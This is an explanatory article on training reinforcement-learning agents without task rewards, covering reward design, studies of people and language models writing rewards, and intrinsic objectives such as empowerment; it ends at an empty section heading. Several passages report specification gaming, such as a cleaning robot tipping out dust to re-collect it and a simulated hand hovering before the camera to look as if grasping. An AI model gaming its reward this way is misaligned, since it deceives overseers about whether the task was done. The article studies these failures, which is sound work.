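# Training agents without a task reward: what they can learn and what people must still specify

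## What a reward function is and who supplies it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize its total score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. Usually a person writes this rule to specify the agent's task, which makes it a task reward. Writing one is harder than it looks, and agents often find ways to score well that the person did not want.

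Since the early 1990s, some researchers have trained agents on intrinsic rewards instead of task rewards. Intrinsic rewards are scores that a program computes from the agent's own experience or predictions, without reference to a particular task. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) suggested that task rewards could become optional for agents that explore with powerful world models, which are learned models that predict what the agent will sense next. Their conceptual paper derives many known objectives from one measure of the gap between two probability distributions and reports no experiments. Assessing their suggestion requires knowing what a task reward does and who would have to do it without one.

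### The learning loop

As an example, a cleaning robot works in a room of nine cells, three by three. The room holds one unit of dust, which is either in a cell or in the robot's dust bag. The state, written s, is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's position and the dust's, so there are 9 × 10 = 90 possible states. The action, a, is what the robot does next: move up, down, left or right, vacuum its current cell, empty the bag there, or wait.

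At each time step the robot observes the state s and takes an action a. It receives a numerical reward r = R(s, a), and the room moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The states, actions, transition probabilities T, reward function R and starting state together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the contents of the bag. The policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy but leaves the reward function as its author wrote it.

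The agent's aim is the largest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. An agent with the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the highest-valued action in each state. For the cleaning robot, these Q-values would fill a table of 90 × 7 = 630 numbers, one for each pair of state and action.

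Q-learning, a standard algorithm, fills in such a table from experience. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, use it in this form:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The bracket adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves toward this sum. Sometimes the agent picks an action at random, so it keeps trying actions it currently rates low.

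### Two rewards for the same robot

Suppose the robot starts in the top-left corner and the dust lies in the top-right corner, two moves away. Two programmers both want a clean floor. One writes a pickup reward, which gives +1 each time the robot vacuums up dust and 0 otherwise. The other writes a clean-floor reward, which gives −1 for each step that ends with dust on the floor and 0 otherwise.

A tidy policy moves right twice, vacuums, and waits from then on. A tipping policy starts the same way, but then empties the bag onto the floor, vacuums the dust up again, and repeats this for ever. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

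| Policy | Pickup reward | Clean-floor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.81 | −1.90 |
| Tipping | 4.26 | −5.74 |
| Never moving | 0 | −10.00 |

Under the pickup reward, the tipping policy is the best one, with a discounted return of γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = 4.26. Q-learning, working correctly, can start learning it after only two updates. With α = 0.5 and all Q-values starting at 0, the first successful vacuuming raises the Q-value of that action to 0.5. If the robot later tips the bag out at random on the same cell, the reward is 0, but the best action in the next state now has a Q-value of 0.5. The Q-value of tipping therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23, while that of waiting is still 0.

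Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, warned that a clever agent scored on the dirt it cleans up would bring in a load of dirt each morning. They added that the owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but weighing the dirt is easier. The clean-floor reward measures the right thing, though it works partly because the program can read the true state of every cell in a toy grid. In a real office, the reward would have to come from a sensor. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes.

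In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues note that this is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the agent found a new way to reach the stated objective. It is a failure only for someone who wanted the blocks stacked. They also argue that the problem grows as algorithms become more capable, since a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

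*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward R, which the agent receives, from a performance function R*, which captures what the designer wants and which the agent never sees. In its boat-race grid, the agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R* counts its net progress round the track. The agent can therefore earn as many points by stepping back and forth on one arrow as by sailing a lap. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms on a suite of such grids. Both learned to maximise R quite well but did badly on R* wherever it differed from R.

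In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. If the clean-floor reward is the true one, the pickup reward is hackable, because switching from tidy to tipping raises the pickup return from 0.81 to 4.26 and lowers the clean-floor return from −1.90 to −5.74.

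### Where the reward comes from

In the Q-learning update, the reward r is just a number, with no record of where it came from. Barto and colleagues write that reinforcement-learning algorithms "don't care" what generates reward signals. The source matters a good deal to the people who build the agent, however, and discussions of training "without a reward" often conflate four different arrangements.

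A person may write the reward, as both programmers did above, or a program may learn it from human behaviour. Someone watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair, or demonstrates the task, and the program fits a reward function that would explain those choices or movements. Nobody writes a formula, but the agent still trains on a task reward and can game it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on human judgements to grasp an object, that learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it.

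A language model can also write the reward function. A person describes the task in ordinary words, and the model returns code that computes R(s, a), so the agent still has a task reward.

Only the remaining arrangement uses no task reward in training, and even there the agent has an objective, because an intrinsic reward replaces r in the same update rule. Jürgen Schmidhuber's early proposal for artificial curiosity, as Barto and colleagues describe it, rewards an agent for improving its predictions rather than for making correct ones. A cleaning robot trained this way would vacuum and tip to learn what those actions do, and its reward would not favour a clean floor over a dirty one. Once the robot could predict the outcome of every action in all 90 states, its reward would fall to zero.

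According to Barto and colleagues, every reward signal arises inside the agent, so its origin can't determine whether it is intrinsic. The pleasure of food, for example, depends on brain circuits and hunger as well as on the food. They see a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They also class intrinsic rewards as primary, which means built in from the start of the agent's life rather than learned by association with food or some other reward. The distinction used here is narrower and depends on whether the reward refers to a particular task.

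Often people reveal the task and its reward only after an initial stage of training, called reward-free pretraining. In *Task-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, McAllister defines the field as learning in an environment without rewards in order to solve downstream tasks quickly. A robot might spend the pretraining stage learning how the dust, the bag and the floor behave, then need very little further practice once it receives the reward for a clean floor.

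### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Many intrinsic rewards measure information, and three quantities recur in them. With logarithms to base 2, all three come out in bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty. The entropy of X is H[X] = E[−log p(x)], the average of −log p(x) over the possible values of X. If the robot is in the centre cell and the dust is equally likely to be in any of the eight surrounding cells, the entropy of the dust's position is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot knows where the dust is, the entropy is zero.

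Mutual information measures how much observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I[X; Y] = H[X] − H[X | Y], where H[X] is the uncertainty about X and H[X | Y] is the average uncertainty that remains after observing Y. A sensor that shows only whether the dust is in a corner leaves four possible cells, which reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is the same in both directions and is zero when the two variables are independent.

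The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL[p ‖ q] = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], measures how far a probability distribution p is from another, q, where E is the average under p. Suppose dust settles only in the four corners, equally often in each, but the robot's model assigns equal probability to all eight cells. The divergence is then 1 bit. It is zero only when the distributions match, and it depends on their order. If the dust could settle in all eight cells and the model gave probability only to the corners, the divergence would be infinite.

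### The supervisor's three jobs

The supervisor is the person or group outside the agent who decides what counts as success. When the supervisor writes a task reward, that one formula serves three purposes. It defines the goal, such as a clean floor rather than a quiet robot. It guides learning by giving the agent a number at every step. It also lets the supervisor evaluate the result by reading the final return as a score. Researchers have separated these three purposes.

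Barto and colleagues use one function to guide an agent's learning and another to judge the result. Their simulated agent lives in a grid of 36 cells with two boxes that may hold food, and it can eat only on the step just after it opens a closed box. The fitness function, which judges the agent, is the amount of food it eats over its lifetime. The reward function, which the agent learns from, depends on its hunger and on whether the boxes are open. The researchers searched 54,000 such reward functions for the one whose agents ate the most. They designed the experiment to show how a search that counts only food could produce a reward for playing with boxes, even though playing doesn't directly provide food.

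An agent can also do well by a standard that it never receives. Russell and Norvig treat the performance measure as something outside observers impose, and they leave it out of the agent's program. For example, a calculator's square-root function meets its standard without containing any representation of it. So people may still be judging an agent that was trained without a reward.

Judging an agent's work can also take too long. Amodei and colleagues imagine scoring an office-cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. No one can do that for every training run, so designers use signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, which the robot can game. Amodei and colleagues discuss showing the agent the true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and having it learn which of the easier signs to trust. In practice, the true reward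 may not even exist as a formula. Leike and colleagues observe that outside toy environments this reward, R*, exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that neither the agent nor the designer has access to it.

The four arrangements divide the work as follows:

| Arrangement | Choosing the goal | Guiding learning | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes the reward | Supervisor | The written formula | Supervisor |
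| A program learns the reward from choices or demonstrations | Supervisor, through examples | The learned reward | Supervisor |
| A language model writes the reward | Supervisor, through a description | The model's formula | Supervisor, perhaps with a model's help |
| Training uses no task reward | Open question | An intrinsic reward | Open question |

An intrinsic reward can clearly take over the role of guiding the agent, at least while there is something left to learn. It is harder to say whether removing the task reward also frees the supervisor from choosing and judging. The supervisor may still do both when selecting the intrinsic reward, designing the training environment, or eventually asking the robot to clean the floor.

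## Studies of people and language models writing rewards

Training without a task reward is appealing in large part because people often write bad ones. Researchers have studied how rewards are written in published papers, in experiments with practitioners, and in systems where a language model writes them. None of these studies compares a written reward with no task reward, so they can show how hard rewards are to write but not whether agents would turn out better without them.

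### Rewards in research on autonomous driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, then studied ten of them closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Eight teams described how they had arrived at their reward, and all eight had used trial and error. Each team chose some terms, such as progress and collisions, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the terms or their weights until the driving looked satisfactory. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its problem, including the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a drive.

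At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to help produce the desired results. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes. Shaping gives the agent more frequent feedback, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers in the closer study used shaping, and none of them discussed whether it changed which policy was best.

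Knox and colleagues then tested the rewards on an easy judgement between a car that stays parked and one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and under seven of those nine rewards the car that crashed had the higher return.

A reward that passes this test can still give a good score to a car that crashes far too often. A toy example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gives a completed trip a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in crashes, the average return is 10p − 50(1 − p), which equals zero at p = 5/6. A car that crashes on one trip in six therefore scores as well as a parked car, and a slightly safer one scores better. Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published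 rewards and compared the results with accident statistics. Under all nine, a car could crash at least 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by their rough estimate, and still score as well as a parked car.

Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties, since an agent that can't yet drive may learn from a large penalty never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Their review covers one field, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The review also shows mainly the rewards that authors settled on, not those they tried and dropped.

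### Thirty practitioners and a four-number reward

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then studied a small game called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true score is the number of steps without hunger.

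The reward function consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The values 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, express the true score exactly. Some tasks have no reward function that does this, as theorems discussed later show.

Trial and error can fit these numbers to the learning algorithm instead of the task. A designer typically tests each candidate with one algorithm, at one setting, and keeps the candidate whose agent does best. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the setups where the designer tested it but loses to that alternative across a wider range. This might happen, for example, when the discount factor γ changes. A reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.91 to the return at γ = 0.99 but only 0.002 at γ = 0.5. Distant food therefore has almost no effect on the agent's choices at γ =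 0.5, so a bonus for drinking might give the agent a useful intermediate goal, while at γ = 0.99 the same bonus might only distract it from eating.

The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different reward functions. With the numbers −1, −1, −1, 0.1, agents spent about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. The researchers also ranked all the rewards by true score at each setting and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Rankings at different discount factors or learning rates had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. For 107 rewards written by practitioners, rankings under four different algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. A designer who finds that a reward works well in one setup therefore learns very little about how it will do in another.

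Those 107 rewards came from an experiment with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. The designers of the ten best agents would receive a $10 bonus. Every available algorithm could learn from the reward values 0, 0, 1, 1, but 97% of the participants still shaped their rewards.

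In 53% of cases, the final reward did not encode the task, meaning that an agent that maximised it perfectly would still get less than the best possible true score in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

The transcripts suggest a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed and turned the ranking into numbers. One participant chose −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1. Under this reward the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best condition gets the most reward and the worst gets the least. Drinking continuously earns about 0.3 per step, which is more than the agent would average by leaving to eat. As a rough estimate, suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty.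 The walk earns 2.7, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and walking back hungry and thirsty loses 9. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because it would keep the agent at the water. That participant's final reward still gave the agent 0.5 for that condition.

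Overfitting was common too. The researchers could check 22 participants for it, and 15 of them had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the true score under one algorithm fell from 138,092 to 1,031. The check used standard settings, so some final rewards may have suited the settings participants chose.

An hour with a toy game is not much like a long engineering project, and seven of the 30 participants were undergraduates. On the other hand, few real projects have a reward defined by only four numbers or a true score that anyone can write down.

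### Scoring a reward before training

Better tools might help people write rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares an expert's ranking of several behaviours with the ranking implied by a reward function. It can be calculated without training an agent. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of behaviours that the two rankings order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

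In the driving example, a car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest has an average return of 4. The reward therefore ranks it above a parked car, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs among the four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Some forms of shaping leave the coefficient unchanged. For example, a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an endless run, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so the ranking stays the same if all the behaviours start in the same way.

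Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for the game Hungry-Thirsty, with an expert's ranking of 12 runs as a guide. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw a coefficient measuring how closely each reward agreed with the ranking, they did so 93% of the time and reported less mental effort. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's true score, which also determined which reward counted as better, so the coefficient in effect gave participants a summary of the right answer. The experiment does show that practitioners have trouble predicting what a reward will do, even in a very small game.

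The sequel, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), set a harder task. Eleven practitioners chose eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land on a pad between two flags. One author acted as the expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs. All participants could see the return that their weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The game's built-in reward achieved 100%, so good weights existed that most participants did not find.

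Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a program to find weights that fit the expert's choices, and agents trained with those weights landed on the pad in 70% of runs. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used the same method to produce drivers in two styles chosen by people, aggressive and timid. The aggressive reward had almost no penalty for collisions, because the examples favoured contact.

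*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes replacing trial and error with a fixed procedure. The designer lists objectives, asks why each one matters, and finds measurable outcomes that stand in for them. The designer then answers a series of "would you rather" questions, each of which rules out about half of the remaining combinations of weights. The paper covers only the procedure and its theory, so it is unknown how well designers would do with it.

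### Handing the job to a language model

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward. These systems mostly follow the same loop:

1. **Propose.** The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Researchers withhold the reference reward, which is the one that comes with the simulator.
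2. **Train.** A separate agent learns from each reward.
3. **Evaluate.** The system compares the agents, using either the benchmark's own score or the judgement of a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text.
4. **Revise.** The language model receives feedback on the results and rewrites the best reward, and the loop starts again.

In one run, the model wrote eight rewards for the task of pressing a button with a robot arm. The best one trained an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst trained one that never succeeded. The system kept the best reward and showed the model how that reward's components, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version.

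*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system, also called Eureka, that uses GPT-4 to write rewards by trial and error. Its full search tried up to 400 candidate rewards for each task, more than a person could reasonably try. Across 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83%. However, this result compares a large search with one finished human reward per task, and Eureka's first attempts were generally worse than the human rewards.

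Eureka also needs a success score, which people had already written for each of these tasks. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person give written feedback on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of 20 viewers preferred the resulting agent to the one from the original search, even though it was slower.

A success score can also miss how an agent reached its goal. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Eureka's reward taught it to throw the package. The paper's own system, RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks and has a vision-language model rate each one from video. The humanoid trained with RDA pushed the package as intended. The main comparison also used a vision-language model to measure how well agents followed instructions, so it doesn't show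 whether people would agree with those ratings.

The *Bird's-Eye View* researchers compared six published systems, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 robot-control tasks. Five of the six trained 40 agents per search. The differences between systems were mostly small. The researchers then took 30 design choices, from earlier work and their own ideas, and added them to existing systems on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

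- keeping the version of each agent from the point in training when its own reward was highest
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- judging candidates by task success
- letting the model refer to the last four turns of its work

Tips on reward writing, access to the simulator's code, and larger pools of surviving candidates had no clear benefit. Some may have effects too small to detect with nine tasks.

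More rounds of revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference reward either. The researchers measured this distance for 40 combinations of system and task on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The distance fell significantly in one case and rose in ten between the first and last rounds.

The researchers also built a system called ERA-U by adding five design choices to RDA. Its search never uses the benchmark score and relies on a vision-language model to judge agents from video frames. It still ranked second overall, behind ERA-S, which is identical except that it selects rewards using the reference reward or, on Meta-World, the benchmark's record of success. ERA-U's result suggests that a model can take over much of the judging within a search. However, people wrote the task descriptions and picked ERA-U's design from 24 versions by comparing benchmark scores on four tasks.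 ERA-U remained second when the researchers left those tasks out of the ranking.

### High scores and strange behaviour

*Bird's-Eye View* checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by having two of its authors rate 257 video clips of trained agents. They judged how fully each agent had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

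| Benchmark | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (physical care) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, partly because they often couldn't see whether the robot's tool was touching its target. Video can also hide more serious problems, such as excessive force. One robot scored well on the reference reward for scratching an itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

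On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning process had caused this, the researchers programmed two behaviours by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained agents. The fault therefore lay in the reward, which people had written. A language model that searches for high scores on such a benchmark can inherit the fault. This is one reason to ask whether automation only moves the specification problem elsewhere, which is the subject of a later section.

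There were only two raters, and both were authors who knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which system had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54). The HumanoidBench correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.47. It comes from only two tasks, and most of the human ratings were close to zero, so they varied little. The finding about the nine agents probably depends less on who did the rating, because the researchers describe high-scoring trained agents as flailing frantically, which few people would call a natural way to walk or crawl.

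The researchers also compared a vision-language model's completion ratings with the benchmark scores. For low-scoring agents, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings, which differed from them by about 0.23 on average. For high-scoring agents, the model's average difference rose to about 0.42, while the average difference for human ratings stayed about the same. If a search relies on such a model to rate its agents, the ratings may therefore be least reliable when the agents are already good.

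## Objectives an agent can compute for itself

When people or language models write rewards, they start from a task. Researchers have also proposed several formulas for intrinsic rewards, which do not refer to a task.

### Prediction error, learning progress and information gain

To use prediction error, the agent learns a forward model, which gives a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state. Its reward is

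r = −log p(s′ | s, a)

This quantity, the surprisal, is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Many systems instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations. Either way, the agent is rewarded for going where its model still predicts badly.

Learning progress rewards improvement in the model:

r = log p_new(s′ | s, a) − log p_old(s′ | s, a)

Here p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities before and after it learns from the latest experience, so the agent has to track how its errors change. Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity belongs to this family. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that it steers an agent away from situations that are fully predictable or completely random.

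Information gain measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its world works. The agent needs a probability distribution over possible models of the world, w, given its experience so far, D. The reward for an action is the expected change in that distribution:

I[w; s′] = E KL[p(w | D, s′) ‖ p(w | D)]

An agent can estimate this before it acts, so it can plan experiments. The variable w can also stand for hidden facts about the current situation. In that case, Hafner and colleagues note, the agent might open a door to see what is behind it.

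Suppose a robot can press two buttons, each connected to a lamp. The robot knows that the first lamp lights at random on half of all presses. The second lamp either always lights or never does, and the robot considers these equally likely. The rewards, in bits, are:

| Reward | Random lamp, every press | Unknown lamp, first press | Unknown lamp, later presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
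| Learning progress | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Prediction error keeps rewarding the robot for watching the random lamp. Later experiments in simulated worlds exposed this weakness. The other two rewards favour the unknown lamp, but only once.

### Entropy of visited states

An agent can also aim to visit as many different states as possible. If d(s) is the fraction of its time that a policy spends in state s, the objective is the entropy

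H[d] = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

The reward for a single visit is −log d(s), which is higher for rarer states. The agent can calculate this from a count of its visits to each state or, when there are too many states to count, from a learned estimate of how common each one is. It doesn't need to predict the results of its actions.

Under this objective, the cleaning robot's best policy visits all 90 of its possible states equally often, which gives an entropy of log₂ 90 = 6.49 bits. The dust would be in the bag a tenth of the time, so the robot would keep the floor dirty the rest of the time.

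### Empowerment in a grid

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Salge and colleagues introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the maximum information that the next n actions can carry to the agent's sensors:

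Empₙ(s) = max I[a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ]

The maximum is over all probability distributions over sequences of n actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do from state s rather than what it normally does. To calculate it, the agent needs a model of where each sequence of n actions would lead.

In a simple grid, an agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. The agent senses its exact position. Every action has one certain result, so H[s′ | a] is zero and the mutual information equals H[s′], the entropy of the next position. This is greatest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each cell it can reach. One-step empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable cells:

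| Position | Reachable cells | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

In a corner, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is. If the agent chose all five equally often, they would carry only 1.37 bits. It reaches the maximum by giving those three actions a combined probability of one third.

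An agent that maximises empowerment prefers states from which it can reach many next states (Leibfried, Pascual-Diaz and Grau-Moya, 2019, *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*). In the grid, it moves away from the walls and then has no reason to go anywhere else. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment is not meant to make an agent explore. An agent with plenty of options may have no reason to learn more about its surroundings, even if it knows little about them.

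The agent must also be able to control and sense the results of its actions. If a faulty motor moved it in a random direction whatever action it chose, its empowerment would be zero, even though its next position would be very uncertain. If it could sense only whether it had moved, its empowerment in an open cell would fall to 1 bit.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon n. On an unlimited grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits for two steps and 7.79 bits for ten. In a room of three by three cells, one-step empowerment is higher in the centre than in the corners. With a horizon of four steps, the agent can reach all nine cells from anywhere, so every position has the same empowerment, log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits.

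The cleaning robot has two more actions, vacuuming and emptying its bag. In the centre of the room, it can normally reach five states in one step. If the dust is underneath it or in its bag, it can reach a sixth by picking the dust up or dropping it, which raises its empowerment to 2.58 bits. A robot that maximised one-step empowerment would carry the dust to the centre. It would then have no preference between keeping the dust in the bag and tipping it onto the floor.

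This kind of objective sometimes produces behaviour that a person would have asked for. Klyubin and colleagues applied it to a cart with a hinged pole on top, a standard test in control theory, and the cart balanced the pole without any stated goal. They still had to supply the equations of motion, the sensors, the available forces and the horizon.

### One divergence for perception and action

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) write in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* that researchers have often chosen objectives an agent can compute for itself by intuition, and used them alone or added them to a task reward. Hafner and colleagues instead try to derive these objectives from a single quantity.

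Their framework has two kinds of variable. The inputs, x, are everything the agent senses. The latent variables, z, are the rest of the system, such as the agent's beliefs about hidden states, the parameters of its world model, and its actions. The actual distribution p(x, z) describes how these variables turn out, given the world and the agent's current policy and beliefs. The target distribution τ(x, z) describes how they should turn out. The agent adjusts its policy and beliefs to minimise the joint divergence between the two:

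KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = E[log p(x, z) − log τ(x, z)]

The target acts as both a world model and a set of preferences. An agent that can't affect its inputs can reduce the divergence only by changing its beliefs to fit those inputs, which amounts to ordinary statistical inference. If the agent can affect its inputs, it can also act to bring them closer to what the target predicts.

The next step is to split each distribution in two, writing p(x, z) as p(x) p(z | x) and τ(x, z) as τ(z) τ(x | z). Rearranging the logarithms gives

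KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)] = E KL[p(z | x) ‖ τ(z)] − E[log τ(x | z) − log p(x)]

The first term keeps the agent's beliefs close to the target's prior, τ(z). The second contains a lower bound on the mutual information between inputs and latent variables. The exact mutual information is E[log p(x | z) − log p(x)], and replacing p(x | z) with τ(x | z) can't increase it. Minimising the divergence raises this bound, so the agent favours latent variables that carry information about its inputs.

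This requires an expressive target, meaning one that can represent how inputs and latent variables depend on each other. A target that treats them as independent, with τ(x, z) = τ(x) τ(z), gives a very different result:

KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x) τ(z)] = I[x; z] + KL[p(x) ‖ τ(x)] + KL[p(z) ‖ τ(z)]

Minimising this divergence pushes the mutual information down.

Hafner and colleagues then separate past inputs, x₁, from future inputs, x₂. They show that the joint divergence is no greater than the sum of four terms:

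- E KL[p(z | x₁) ‖ τ(z)], which keeps beliefs simple
- −E[log τ(x₁ | z) − log p(x₁)], which rewards beliefs that account for past inputs
- E KL[p(x₂ | x₁, z) ‖ τ(x₂ | x₁)], which draws future inputs towards the preferred ones
- −E[log τ(z | x₁, x₂) − log p(z | x₁)], which rewards future inputs that are informative about the latent variables

The agent can't change the past, so the first two terms affect only its beliefs. Together they produce representation learning, in which the agent finds a compact description of what it has sensed. Its actions can still affect future inputs, so the last term produces exploration. The kind of exploration depends on the latent variable:

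| Latent variable | Target | Resulting objective |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Independent of inputs | Randomness in the choice of actions |
| Actions | Expressive | Empowerment |
| Skills, each lasting several steps | Expressive | Skill discovery |
| Hidden states or model parameters | Expressive | Information gain |

The empowerment in this table differs slightly from the grid example. Klyubin and colleagues measure the options an agent has, while Hafner and colleagues measure how much it uses them. An agent that always stays in a corner has 1.58 bits of empowerment by the first measure and zero by the second.

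Without latent variables, the divergence is −E[log τ(x)] − H[x], so an agent that minimizes it seeks inputs that are both preferred and varied. Hafner and colleagues treat some prediction-error rewards as estimates of the input entropy H[x]. They argue that agents should seek information gain instead of large prediction errors, because doing so leads to inputs that are diverse but still predictable.

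### Where a task reward enters

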